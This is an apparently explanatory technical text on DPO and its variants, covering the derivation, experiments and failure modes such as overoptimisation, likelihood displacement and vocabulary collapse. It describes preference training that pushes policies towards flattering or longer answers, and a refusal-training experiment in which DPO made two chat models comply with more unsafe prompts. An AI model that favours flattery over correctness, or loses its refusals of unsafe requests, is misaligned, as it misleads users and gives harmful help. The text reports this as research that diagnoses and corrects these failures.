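DPO uses only two models, the policy and the reference policy. It trains only the policy and generates no responses during training. Because the reference policy and the responses in the dataset don't change, developers can compute the reference probabilities once, before training. The loss takes fewer than ten lines of code.

### The best policy for a given reward

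The derivation starts from the objective that PPO maximises. For a given prompt, this is the average, over the policy's responses y, of

r(y) − β log(π(y) / π_ref(y))

PPO improves the policy by trial and error, but if the reward is known, a formula gives the best possible policy exactly. Researchers had known this formula for years. To derive it, divide the objective by −β, which turns the maximisation into a minimisation of the average of

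log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) − r(y)/β

Since r(y)/β is the logarithm of exp(r(y)/β), this is the same as

log(π(y) / [π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)])

The expression in square brackets gives every response a positive number, but these numbers do not add up to 1, so they are not yet probabilities. Call their sum Z. Dividing each of them by Z gives a proper policy:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

The quantity to minimise is the KL divergence of π from π*, minus log Z. Training cannot change Z, which depends only on the prompt, the rewards, β and the reference policy. The KL divergence is zero if π equals π* and positive otherwise, so π* is the best policy.

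Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, with reference probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and rewards of 0, 1 and 2. If β is 1, the formula multiplies the three probabilities by 1, 2.72 and 7.39, which gives 0.70, 0.54 and 0.74. Dividing each of these by their sum, 1.98, gives the probabilities in the fourth column.

| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Best policy if β is 1 | Best policy if β is 0.5 |
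|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 0 | 35% | 9% |
| B | 20% | 1 | 27% | 19% |
| C | 10% | 2 | 37% | 71% |

Halving β almost doubles the probability of response C. A smaller β increases both the benefit of an accurate evaluator and the harm from an inaccurate one. Suppose C's reward of 2 is the evaluator's mistake and its true value is −1. The reference policy's responses then have an average true value of 0.10, while the "best" policy averages −0.10 if β is 1 and −0.52 if β is 0.5. With the correct reward, training would have cut C's probability to 3% or less in both cases. Overrating a response by e multiplies its odds by exp(e/β), so this three-point mistake multiplies C's odds by 20 if β is 1 and by about 400 if β is 0.5.

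### From the best policy to a loss

The formula is hard to use directly, because Z is a sum over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible responses of just ten tokens. Rafailov and colleagues avoided computing Z by using the formula in reverse, to find the reward for which a given policy would be best. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(y) = β log(π*(y) / π_ref(y)) + β log Z

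In the example with β at 1, the probability of response C rose from 10% to 37%. The logarithm of the ratio of the new probability to the old is 1.32, and adding log Z, which is 0.68, gives C's reward of 2. For response B, the log ratio is 0.32, and adding the same 0.68 gives its reward of 1.

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards. Both responses answer the same prompt, so β log Z is the same for both and cancels:

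P(A preferred to B) = σ(β log(π*(A) / π_ref(A)) − β log(π*(B) / π_ref(B)))

This predicts people's choices from two policies alone, without a reward model or Z. The last step is to replace π* with the policy in training, π, and adjust it until it predicts the recorded choices as well as possible. For each preference pair, DPO minimises

loss = −log σ(β log(π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)) − β log(π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected)))

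This is the reward model's loss from the earlier pipeline, with β times a log-ratio in place of each score.

### One pair, and the gradient

Suppose β is 0.1 and the log-ratios are +2 for the chosen response and −3 for the rejected one. The policy is then about 7.4 times as likely as the reference policy to write the chosen response, and about a twentieth as likely to write the rejected one. Multiplying by β gives 0.2 and −0.3, a margin of 0.5. The predicted probability of the person's choice is σ(0.5), or 62%, and the loss is 0.47. Before training, both log-ratios were zero and the loss was 0.69.

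A prediction of 62% takes large changes in the probabilities of whole responses, but small changes to each token can add up to these. In a response of 100 tokens, a log-ratio of 2 takes an average change of only 0.02 in each token's log-probability.

The gradient shows how one pair changes the policy. If r̂ stands for β times a response's log-ratio, the gradient of the loss is

−β × σ(r̂(rejected) − r̂(chosen)) × [∇ log π(chosen) − ∇ log π(rejected)]

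where ∇ marks the direction in which changing the parameters raises a quantity fastest. Training moves against the gradient, so the bracket makes the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely. The σ term is the same weight as in reward-model training, one minus the predicted probability of the person's choice, so surprising labels again count most, including mistaken ones. It starts at 0.5 and has fallen to 0.38 in the example.

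The weight is essential. Rafailov and colleagues also tried raising the log-probability of chosen responses and lowering that of rejected ones without it, and on summarisation the resulting policy wrote the word "when" over and over. Without the weight, training keeps lowering the probability of a rejected response long after the policy has learned to avoid it.

The reference policy affects only the weight of the update, not its direction. PPO applies a KL penalty to every response the policy samples, but DPO has no such penalty. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, note that DPO enforces its KL constraint only at the optimal solution, not during optimisation. The loss also depends only on the difference between the log-ratios. Log-ratios of −1 and −6 would give the same loss of 0.47 as +2 and −3, although the chosen response would have become less likely, a problem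 researchers later studied as likelihood displacement.

### The reward inside the policy

DPO removes the separate reward model but still fits a reward. The *implicit reward* of a response is

r̂(y) = β log(π(y) / π_ref(y))

Anyone with both the trained policy and the reference policy can compute the implicit reward for any response, including one that nobody has compared. The paper's subtitle therefore calls the language model "secretly a reward model". If people slightly favour long or flattering responses, training can bias the implicit reward towards them, and the same update biases the policy too.

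Rafailov and colleagues prove that the implicit reward, although it has to come from a ratio of probabilities, can represent the same choices and best policies as a separate network's score. They call two reward functions equivalent if, for each prompt, they differ by the same amount on every response. For example, rewards of 0, 1 and 2 are equivalent to 10, 11 and 12. Equivalent rewards predict the same choices and have the same best policy. The theorem states that every reward function is equivalent to exactly one implicit reward if β is positive and the reference policy gives every response a probability above zero. In the example with β at 1, the implicit reward is −0.68, 0.32 and 1.32.

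DPO and RLHF therefore have the same best policy if people's choices fit the Bradley-Terry model. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) proves that this holds even when choices don't fit the model, as long as some finite set of rewards minimises the Bradley-Terry loss. Both results assume exact optimisation over all possible policies. Real networks have limited capacity, and training stops before it reaches an optimum, so the two methods can still produce different policies from the same preference pairs.

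### The original experiments

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three tasks, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. In the first, a version of GPT-2 was given the openings of film reviews and had to continue them positively. The model wrote four continuations for each of 25,000 openings, and a sentiment classifier picked the preferred continuation in each of the six possible pairs. The researchers also treated the classifier's score as the true reward, so they could measure it directly.

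Across 22 training runs with various methods and settings, DPO achieved the highest reward at every KL divergence from the reference policy. It beat PPO even when PPO was trained on the classifier's true score. Both methods have the same objective, and no policy can achieve more reward at a given KL than that objective's exact solution. PPO therefore fell short of the solution, which is evidence that DPO was the better optimiser here, at least against these implementations of PPO.

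The second task was summarising Reddit posts, using the comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues had collected. GPT-4 judged each summary against one written by a person. DPO won 61% of the time and PPO 57%, both at a sampling *temperature* of 0, which means always choosing the most likely token. PPO got much worse at higher temperatures, where sampling is more random, while DPO was less affected. DPO's best win rate was also higher than best-of-n sampling's. The team had barely tuned β, so DPO might have done better with more tuning.

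The researchers also had people compare DPO's summaries with PPO's best ones, and people preferred DPO's 58% of the time. GPT-4's preference depended on one sentence in its instructions. It preferred DPO's summaries 54% of the time when asked for a concise summary, but only 47% of the time when asked just for the important points. The main results use the instructions that asked for concision, because GPT-4 otherwise favoured longer and more repetitive summaries than people did. With those instructions, GPT-4 agreed with people on 67% of these comparisons, about as often as people agreed with one another (65%).

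The same policies then summarised news articles without further training. DPO's summaries beat the human-written ones 36% of the time and PPO's 26%, so DPO kept its lead on unfamiliar material.

The third task was replying to a single message, with 170,000 of Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness conversations as data. The researchers first fine-tuned Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, on the preferred responses, and then applied DPO. With GPT-4 as the judge, DPO was the only computationally efficient method whose replies improved on the preferred responses in the test data. Its replies were also about as good as or better than the best of 128 samples chosen by a reward model.

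The dialogue experiment provides little evidence about PPO. The team tried a public model trained with PPO but could not find a prompt or temperature at which it beat the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia without fine-tuning, so they used best-of-128 as a rough substitute for PPO. GPT-4's verdicts were also sometimes doubtful. When a user asked for help with an essay on the Civil Rights Movement, the DPO model produced a rambling reply that ran to the length limit and stated that the movement had helped to bring about the Civil Rights Movement. GPT-4 rated this above a short reply asking what the essay was about, because it was more detailed.

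### Spread through open models

Other methods from 2023 also avoided reinforcement learning. SLiC-HF trained the policy to make preferred responses more likely than rejected ones by a set margin. RRHF trained the policy on ranked lists of responses but still needed a reward model to rank them. DPO became the most popular of these methods. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, attribute its widespread adoption to its simplicity and stability.

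An early success was Zephyr-7B, a chat model that a team at Hugging Face built from the open model Mistral-7B. They trained it with DPO in a few hours on 16 graphics processors, using preferences from AI models rather than people. A copy of its model card, Hugging Face's *zephyr 7b beta 5.0bpw exl2*, describes it as the highest-ranked chat model of its size on two benchmarks at release. On one of them, MT-Bench, which rates answers out of ten, an earlier version of Zephyr scored 6.88, while Xwin-LM, a PPO-trained model of the same size, scored 6.19. This is weak evidence for DPO over PPO, since Mistral's own chat model scored 6.84.

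Developers who used DPO often still relied on a reward model to prepare their data. In one set-up, Meng and colleagues had each model write five responses to every prompt. A separate evaluator scored them, and the highest-scoring response became the chosen one and the lowest-scoring the rejected one. Switching to a stronger evaluator improved the results significantly. The evaluator's errors can still reach the policy this way, through the labels rather than through a reward during training.

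### IPO, KTO and SimPO

Researchers soon proposed many variants of DPO. The table gives the losses of three of the best known, where h is the chosen response's log-ratio minus the rejected one's, s is the log-ratio of a single response, and a is the average log-probability per token of a response under the policy. The last column gives Meng and colleagues' results for two versions of Mistral-7B, as length-adjusted win rates against GPT-4 Turbo on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark. Before preference training, the two versions scored 8.4% and 17.1%.

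| Method | Data | Loss | Win rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Pairs | −log σ(βh) | 15.1%, 26.8% |
| IPO | Pairs | (h − 1/(2τ))² | 11.8%, 20.3% |
| KTO | Single responses, good or bad | 1 − σ(β(s − z)) if good, 1 − σ(β(z − s)) if bad | 13.1%, 24.5% |
| SimPO | Pairs | −log σ(β(a chosen − a rejected) − γ) | 21.5%, 32.1% |

*Identity preference optimisation* (IPO), from Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues, addresses the case where one response in a pair always wins. The Bradley-Terry model can then fit the data perfectly only with an infinite gap in reward, so DPO's best policy never gives the losing response, however large β is. Unanimous labels are common, because most pairs have only one label. Even if 80% of people prefer a response, three labellers will all choose it about half the time. A separate reward model offers some protection, because in practice it never fits an infinite gap.

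IPO instead gives h a finite target, 1/(2τ), where τ plays the role of β. If τ is 0.1, the target is 5. In the worked example above, h was already 2 − (−3), or 5, so IPO would stop there while DPO would keep pushing the responses apart. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested IPO only on toy problems with three or four possible responses. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023), a response to an early version of their paper, objects that IPO, like DPO, limits only the ratio between the two responses' probabilities, so each probability can still move far from the reference policy's.

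*Kahneman-Tversky optimisation* (KTO) needs only a label of good or bad for each response, which is cheaper to collect than a comparison. It is named after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who found that people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point. In KTO this point, z, is an estimate of the policy's KL divergence from the reference policy. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that KTO matched or beat DPO in models of 1 to 30 billion parameters. In one test with a 7-billion-parameter model, it did so even after they discarded 90% of the good examples. They conclude that no single loss is best everywhere, which fits the lower scores for KTO in the table.

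KTO also gives less weight than DPO to very surprising labels. If β(s − z) is −5 for a response labelled good, KTO almost ignores the example, while DPO gives a pair with a margin of −5 nearly its full weight. This protects KTO from mislabelled data but may also stop it learning from difficult examples. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that when labels conflict, KTO's best policy, with default settings, always gives the response that the majority prefers. They present this as an advantage over DPO, which may still favour the minority's choice if the reference policy strongly favoured it. But the same property means that if 55% of raters prefer a flattering answer to a correct one, KTO's best policy would always give the flattering answer.

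*Simple preference optimisation* (SimPO), from Meng and colleagues, drops the reference policy and uses β times the average log-probability per token as the reward. This average is closer to what determines which text a model writes, but they found that after DPO training the chosen response had the higher average in only about half of the training pairs. Averaging also removes the disadvantage that longer responses have when log-probabilities are summed. SimPO also sets a target margin, γ, typically between 0.5 and 1.5, by which the chosen response's reward should exceed the rejected response's. SimPO had the highest win rates in the table, but on MT-Bench all four methods were within 0.6 points of one another.

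SimPO has no KL term because it uses no reference policy. Meng and colleagues report that the policy stayed close to its starting point anyway, which they attribute to a low learning rate, varied data and the robustness of language models. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) raises a concern about the margin, which makes the loss keep pushing the two responses apart even after the chosen one has become more likely, whether or not what it states is true.

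## How DPO goes wrong, 2024 to 2026

Overoptimisation occurs in DPO even though there is no separate reward model for the policy to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found that quality rises and then falls as the policy moves away from the reference policy, much as Gao and colleagues had found with reward models. Researchers have since described other failures, in which training makes the preferred responses less likely or reverses a preference that the data clearly support.

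### Overoptimisation without a reward model

This study has the same lead author as the original DPO paper. The team trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They compared the DPO, IPO and SLiC losses at seven values of β each, using GPT-4 to judge the summaries against human-written ones.

With all three losses, the win rate at first rose with the KL divergence and then fell. At low values of β, which let the policy move furthest, the policy typically did best about a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data and then got worse. Training had not yet used any pair twice, so repetition can't be the cause. The smallest model overoptimised almost immediately, while the largest was more robust. IPO, which sets a finite target for the gap between the log-ratios, kept policies closer to the reference and showed little or no decline with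 the largest model. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates well, but so did a simple quadratic in the square root of the KL divergence, so the results are better evidence for the rise and fall than for that formula.

Length was part of the problem. Rafailov and colleagues found that the length of a policy's summaries predicted their implicit reward best in the smallest model and in policies that had stayed close to the reference. They suspect that a model with little capacity, or one held close to the reference, relies on the simplest feature available. When they added a length penalty to the loss, quality still rose and then fell as policies moved further from the reference, and the penalty may have made this worse. The policies must therefore also have been exploiting something other than length.

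For DPO and SLiC, the accuracy of the implicit reward had little or no correlation with the win rate. This accuracy is how often the implicit reward ranks the chosen response above the rejected one on pairs held out from training. It would be a convenient warning sign because developers can measure it without generating and judging new text. For IPO there was a weak correlation, but only because larger models did better on both measures, and it disappeared among models of the same size. The training loss was no more informative.

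### Responses that the loss ignores

PPO scores whatever the policy writes, whereas DPO works only with the two responses in each pair. Rafailov and colleagues argue that this leaves the policy badly under-constrained. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, which the reference policy gives equally often. The data contain two comparisons of A and B, and each response was preferred once. Any policy that gives A and B equal probability then minimises the loss, even one that almost always gives C, which nobody has judged.

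This can happen even when the labels don't conflict. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), a survey of the mathematics, gives an example in which the policy gives the rejected response zero probability. The loss is then at its minimum whether the chosen response has a probability of 99% or 1%, and the remaining probability can go to a response outside the data. The proof that DPO and RLHF have the same best policy assumes that the comparisons cover every response. Without that coverage, DPO has solutions that RLHF lacks.

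Training might still avoid the bad solutions, so Rafailov and colleagues tested this on a toy problem. They trained a small network to choose a path through a tree with three options at each step, using one preferred path and one rejected path as data. With DPO, IPO and SLiC, both training paths became less likely, and substantial probability moved to paths outside the data.

Sampling from the policy during training appears to help. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) compared DPO with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that scores responses from the current policy, on a model that had to answer in a strict format. On unfamiliar requests, the DPO-trained model lost the format when β was low. The GRPO-trained model kept it 100% of the time even with no KL penalty, presumably because GRPO could penalise malformed answers as the model produced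 them during training.

### Likelihood displacement

DPO's loss depends only on the gap between two log-ratios, so it can fall even when the chosen response becomes less likely. Suppose β is 0.1, and training takes the chosen response's log-ratio to −5 and the rejected one's to −20. The policy has become about 150 times less likely to write the chosen response. But the gap is 15, so the margin is 1.5 and the loss is −ln σ(1.5), or 0.20. That is much lower than the loss of 0.47 in the earlier worked example, where the chosen response had become more likely.

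Probabilities add up to 1, so if both responses in a pair become less likely, others must become more likely. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call the fall in the chosen responses' probability *likelihood displacement*. Earlier researchers had blamed it on limited model capacity, long responses or interference between training examples, but Razin's team showed that it can happen with a single prompt and one-word answers. The prompt asked whether the model agreed with a statement. The team first fine-tuned the model to give the preferred word, then applied DPO to one pair. The table gives the largest fall in that word's probability during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

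| Model | Preference | Probability of the preferred word | Words that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 96% to 27% | Variants of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 85% to 1% | Variants of "no", and "Yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 99% to 3% | Variants of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 98% to 39% | Variants of "sure", and "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |

When the preferred and rejected words had similar meanings, DPO often moved probability from the preferred word to one with the opposite meaning, so training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" could teach it to say "Yes". For pairs with opposite meanings, the probability mostly went to other spellings of the preferred word, such as one with a space in front.

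### Why similar responses cause trouble

A language model turns the text so far into a list of numbers, its *hidden state*, and stores another list for each token. It scores a token by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. When DPO trains on a pair of one-word answers, it moves the hidden state in the direction of the preferred word's list minus the rejected word's list, so whatever the two words have in common cancels out.

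Suppose each list has only two entries, and the list for "No" minus the list for "Never" is (−1, 2). Training then moves the hidden state by that amount.

| Word | List | Change in score | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | (2, 1) | 0 | 85% | 13% |
| Never | (3, −1) | −5 | 5% | under 0.01% |
| Yes | (−2, 1) | +4 | 10% | 87% |

The gap in score between "No" and "Never" has widened by 5, so the loss has fallen. The first entry could stand for how negative a word is. "Never" is more negative than "No", so subtracting its list from the list for "No" makes the hidden state less negative, which raises the score of "Yes" the most.

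For longer responses, the hidden states along the way matter too. Razin and colleagues derived a measure of similarity from them, the *centred hidden embedding similarity* (CHES) score:

CHES = H(chosen) · H(rejected) − H(chosen) · H(chosen)

H is the sum of the hidden states at every position in a response, and the dot means the same multiply-and-add operation. A higher score predicts more displacement. If H is (3, 1) for the chosen response and (4, 1) for the rejected one, the score is 13 − 10, or 3. If the rejected response's H is (1, 3) instead, the score is 6 − 10, or −4.

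To test this, the team scored every pair in UltraFeedback, a large public set of responses with ratings from AI models, and trained on groups of 512 pairs at five levels of the score. In all the models they tried, higher-scoring groups produced more displacement. In the lowest-scoring group, the chosen responses became more likely, as DPO intends. Neither the number of edits needed to turn one response into the other nor a comparison of only the final hidden states predicted displacement.

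### Safety training that reduced refusals

The same effect can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues took two models that already refused most unsafe requests and tried to make them refuse more. Each model answered every unsafe prompt twice. A judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or compliance, and the researchers marked refusals as preferred. When both answers had the same label, they used a reward model to choose between them.

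After DPO, the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and that of Gemma-2B-IT fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. Refusals fell by similar amounts on prompts held out from training. No training pair ranked compliance above a refusal, and the training did not reward helpfulness. The models were already fairly safe, so for more than 70% of prompts both answers in the pair were refusals. Lowering the probability of one refusal also lowered the probability of similar refusals, and compliant answers became more likely.

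The researchers then kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest similarity scores, after adjusting the scores for length, and refusal rates rose. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but refusals fell again when they kept more. Most of the high-scoring pairs contained either two refusals or two compliant answers, and training on either type alone reduced refusals. Another remedy was to train on responses from a varied set of models, labelled by people, which caused no displacement. Filtering is simpler, but here it discarded most of the data.

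### When displacement is harmless

Displacement does no harm if the responses that gain probability are as good as the one that loses it. A user would not care, for example, if probability moved from "Yes" to "yes". DPO has improved many general-purpose assistants, so Razin and colleagues suggest that displacement is often harmless in ordinary instruction following. Training on refusals is riskier because the two responses in many pairs are alike and the alternative to a refusal can be dangerous.

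Some fall in the chosen responses' probability is expected. Developers often start DPO from a policy that has just learned to imitate the chosen responses, so these are roughly a sample of what the reference policy writes. If the reference policy writes two responses equally often and training shifts their probabilities to 90% and 10%, the log-ratios are +0.59 and −1.61, which average −0.51 over the reference policy's responses. This average is negative for any policy that differs from the reference, however much better it is. Rafailov and colleagues plotted win rates against the fall in the chosen responses' log-probability and found that win rates rose with a moderate fall and declined with a larger one.

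The fall in the likelihood of chosen responses may also come from very few tokens. In *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026) examined Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after DPO. The log-probability of most tokens had changed by less than 2.5, but the worst-affected token in a response had typically fallen by about 10. A fall of 10 in one token makes the whole response about 22,000 times less likely, while the rest of the text remains almost as likely as before. This helps explain why a policy can write better text even though the chosen responses have become much less likely.

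### Unlimited clean data can still reverse a preference

Displacement depends on how each training step changes the policy. Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, prove that DPO can fail even with unlimited data, labels that follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, and an optimiser that finds the lowest possible loss.

In their example, responses A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 3 and 1, so B is best. The policy has one adjustable number, θ, and gives A, B and C probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. Raising θ makes A more likely and B less likely. Training starts at θ = 0, where all three are equally likely.

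Nearly all the comparisons are between A and C. People choose A in 73% of these, because its reward is higher by 1. DPO's implicit reward is βθ higher for A than for C, so if β is 1, DPO fits these comparisons by setting θ to about 1. That makes B, the best response, the least likely of the three. A reward model that scores each response separately could learn all three rewards from the same data, because when data is unlimited, even a tiny share of comparisons involving B is enough. RLHF would then set θ to about −1.

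| Response | True reward | Before training | After DPO | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 33% | 67% | 9% |
| B | 3 | 33% | 9% | 66% |
| C | 1 | 33% | 24% | 25% |
| Average reward | | 2.00 | 1.85 | 2.42 |

DPO looks for the implicit reward that best fits the comparisons, but a policy with few parameters can express only some implicit rewards. In this example, raising A's implicit reward relative to C lowers B's by the same amount. A's true reward is 1 above C's and B's is 2 above C's, and no value of θ can produce both. Statisticians call such a model *misspecified*. DPO then finds a compromise that gives the most weight to the most frequent comparisons, which in this example don't include B.

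Real language models have billions of parameters, but the number of possible responses is far larger, so they cannot express every implicit reward either. The example does not show how much this limit matters in practice. It also favours RLHF, since real reward models have limited capacity too.

Gopalan and colleagues propose a remedy called AuxDPO, which gives each response in the training data an adjustable offset that is added to the implicit reward during training. A penalty steers the offsets towards combinations that would not change the best RLHF policy, at least for small changes to the policy. In the example, such offsets raise A and B equally. With an offset of 1.5 for both and θ at −0.5, A's total is 1 and B's is 2, as required. The final policy uses only θ and gives B 51% of the time. It falls short of RLHF's 66% because AuxDPO relies on an approximation that is accurate only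 when β is large.

AuxDPO also did better on real models. Llama-3.1-8B answered 25.4% of questions correctly on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test, before preference training. After training on UltraFeedback, it scored 27.1% with DPO, 31.7% with IPO and 39.3% with AuxDPO. On the law questions, DPO lowered the score from 27.3% to 23.6%, while AuxDPO raised it to 34.5%. These results show that the extra offsets help, but not that misspecification was holding DPO back.

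### When the reference policy starts far behind

A low loss also doesn't guarantee that the policy favours the response people prefer. Suppose the reference policy's log-probability for the preferred response is 20 lower than for the other. For responses of 100 tokens, that is an average difference of only 0.2 per token. If people choose the preferred response 75% of the time and β is 0.1, the policy that minimises the loss narrows the gap by ln 3/0.1, or about 11. The other response is still about 8,000 times as likely.

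Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* that this happens whenever the reference policy favours the wrong response by a log-probability gap larger than the difference in reward divided by β. They conclude that DPO and RLHF are equivalent only when the reference policy is good enough. That seems too strong because, as they acknowledge, RLHF's best policy would favour the same wrong response. The fault lies in the KL penalty that both methods share. Their method adds a constraint that pushes the policy to favour the chosen response outright, and they report better benchmark results than with DPO. The constraint presumably also makes mistaken labels more harmful.

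### Changing the loss

The most obvious way to stop displacement is to add a supervised term, which rewards the policy for giving the chosen response a high probability. A variant called DPO-Positive penalises the policy only if that probability falls below its starting value. In the refusal experiment, a supervised term prevented the drop in refusals, but filtering the data led to more refusals than adding the term did.

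N-DPO, a method from Im and colleagues, instead penalises changes in the combined probability of the two responses. Suppose the reference policy gives A 40%, B 30% and C 30%, and people prefer B to A. One policy gives A 20%, B 50% and C 30%. Another gives A 4%, B 10% and C 86%. In both, B is 2.5 times as likely as A, so DPO's loss is the same. But the combined probability of A and B stays at 70% in the first policy and falls to 14% in the second. The penalty is proportional to the square of the logarithm of the ratio between the new total and the old, so it is zero for the first policy and large for the second. For real responses, N-DPO uses average probabilities per token so that long responses do not distort the total.

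The table gives their length-adjusted win rates on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark after training on UltraFeedback.

| Method | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 18.2% | 18.8% | 4.5% |
| DPO | 23.7% | 21.7% | 9.0% |
| DPO with a supervised term | 20.1% | 4.1% | 2.7% |
| DPO-Positive | 18.2% | 15.9% | 4.4% |
| N-DPO | 25.5% | 25.0% | 9.9% |

Preventing displacement is not enough by itself. The supervised term left two of the three models worse than before preference training, perhaps because it made them imitate responses that were no better than their own. It did raise Mistral-7B's average on seven tests of knowledge and reasoning by 3.9 points, while DPO lowered it by 2.8 and N-DPO by 1.0. For Llama-3.1-8B, DPO lowered the same average by 3.3 points and N-DPO raised it by 3.0. Adding the same penalty to SimPO raised OLMo-7B's win rate but slightly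 lowered the other two models' rates.

A different approach is to replace the KL divergence from which DPO derives its loss. If t is the ratio of a response's new probability to its old one, that response contributes t ln t to the KL divergence, weighted by its old probability. This term is lowest when t is 1/e, or about 0.37. Normally that does no harm, because lowering the probability of some responses raises that of others, and the total penalty grows. But DPO's loss involves only the responses in the data. In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026), Pipano, Sabach and colleagues prove that the same loss also follows from a penalty that covers only those responses. Under that penalty, the best policy gives each of them at most 37% of its original probability, as long as some response outside the data has a reward at least as high.

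Their replacement, SquaredPO, uses ½(ln t)², which is lowest when t is 1, meaning the probability has not changed. The loss divides β by t for each response, so if a chosen response becomes half as likely, its β doubles and restrains further change more strongly. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to summarise Reddit posts and had GPT-4 compare its summaries with those of the original model. They also tested χPO, an earlier method that adds a second penalty alongside the KL divergence.

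| Passes through the data | DPO | χPO | SquaredPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% | 51.2% | 50.8% |
| 2 | 45.0% | 48.9% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 34.7% | 48.3% | 51.0% |

SquaredPO prevented the decline, but its summaries were hardly better than the original model's at any point. The chosen responses still became less likely on average, though by much less than with DPO. Under DPO, 99.6% of the chosen responses that lost probability in the first pass kept losing it in every later pass, compared with 4.2% under SquaredPO. The team used standard settings for DPO and did not tune SquaredPO, so SquaredPO might do better with tuning. They also used a very low β of 0.01, which makes it easier for DPO to overoptimise.

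### Vocabulary collapse

*ECHO* (Li, Javanmardi and colleagues, October 2026) described models that ranked responses almost perfectly but could no longer write. In the main experiments, the models trained on lists of four driving decisions, ranked by how severe their consequences would be. The loss scored each response by its average log-probability per token. With only two responses, it is the same as SimPO's loss without the target margin. After training, Llama-2-7B put the best response first in 99.5% of new lists, but when asked to write, it repeated the meaningless string "textt" in almost every sample. Of the 17 base models tested, 14 collapsed onto either a single token or different forms of one word.

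The cause was that training shifted the hidden states in nearly the same direction at every position, in both chosen and rejected responses. In four collapsing runs, this shared shift lowered the log-probability of both kinds of response by 15 to 65 nats per token but changed the difference between them by less than 3. A loss that depends only on this difference barely counteracts such a shift. As the shift grows, it raises some token's score more than the others', until that token scores higher than the one the model would otherwise have written.

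The researchers confirmed this by adding the shift to an untrained copy of the model, which then collapsed. Random shifts of the same size did not cause collapse. When they cancelled half of the shift's effect on a collapsed model's token scores, the share of repetitive or nearly empty samples fell from 100% to zero.

Standard DPO did not collapse, because its weight on each pair shrinks much sooner. The weight falls to about 1% of its initial value once β times the difference in score reaches 5. With log-probabilities averaged over tokens and the β of 0.12 used in the main experiments, that takes a difference of 42 nats per token. DPO sums log-probabilities over the whole response, so with a β of 0.1 it needs 50 nats in total, or about 0.3 per token in a response of 182 tokens. SimPO is in between, at 2.4 nats per token. Adding a reference policy to the per-token loss did not prevent the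 collapse.

After a little over two passes through UltraFeedback, only 1% of DPO's samples were repetitive or nearly empty, and a reward model scored DPO's samples above the base model's 66% of the time. When Li and colleagues used SimPO to train all the parameters of a base model for the same time, 80% of samples were repetitive or nearly empty for Llama-2 and 86% for Llama-3.1. Developers normally run SimPO after supervised fine-tuning, and Li and colleagues found no collapse when they started from the fine-tuned model released by SimPO's creators and used their settings. Quality still fell with longer training, as the share of SimPO's samples that the reward model scored above the starting model's dropped from 63% to 34%.

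The researchers tested several fixes for displacement on Llama-2 with the driving data. A supervised term, N-DPO and DPO-Positive all failed to stop the build-up. With these methods, 71% to 81% of the probability that training removed from the base model's predictions still went to one rare token. The supervised term did limit visible repetition to 2% of samples, compared with 18% for N-DPO and 24% for DPO-Positive. Penalising the shift itself, and removing it from the loss calculation for rejected responses, prevented the build-up in all four models tested and reduced ranking accuracy only slightly.

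Ranking accuracy did not reveal these problems. Across 17 runs on UltraFeedback, runs that ranked new pairs more accurately tended to produce samples that two reward models scored lower, with correlations of −0.78 and −0.79. Rafailov and colleagues had found no correlation. The difference probably reflects the choice of runs, since many of the 17 used losses that push much harder than DPO's.

### What better data can fix

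Training on pairs in which one response is clearly better reduces displacement. Close pairs are common in preference data. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that the ratings of the two responses differ by less than one point in about half of UltraFeedback's pairs. When they ran DPO on 5,000 pairs from each of three levels of difference, the policy did best with the largest differences and worst with the smallest.

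Developers can still use the close pairs. Pang's team first applied DPO to the clearer pairs, then used the 7,387 closest ones for supervised training on the chosen response alone. This did better than DPO on three benchmarks with AI judges. In *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) use close pairs to test small random changes to the policy's parameters. They note which changes make the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely, and combine these into an update. Unlike DPO, which can treat a change that lowers both probabilities as an improvement, this method does not.

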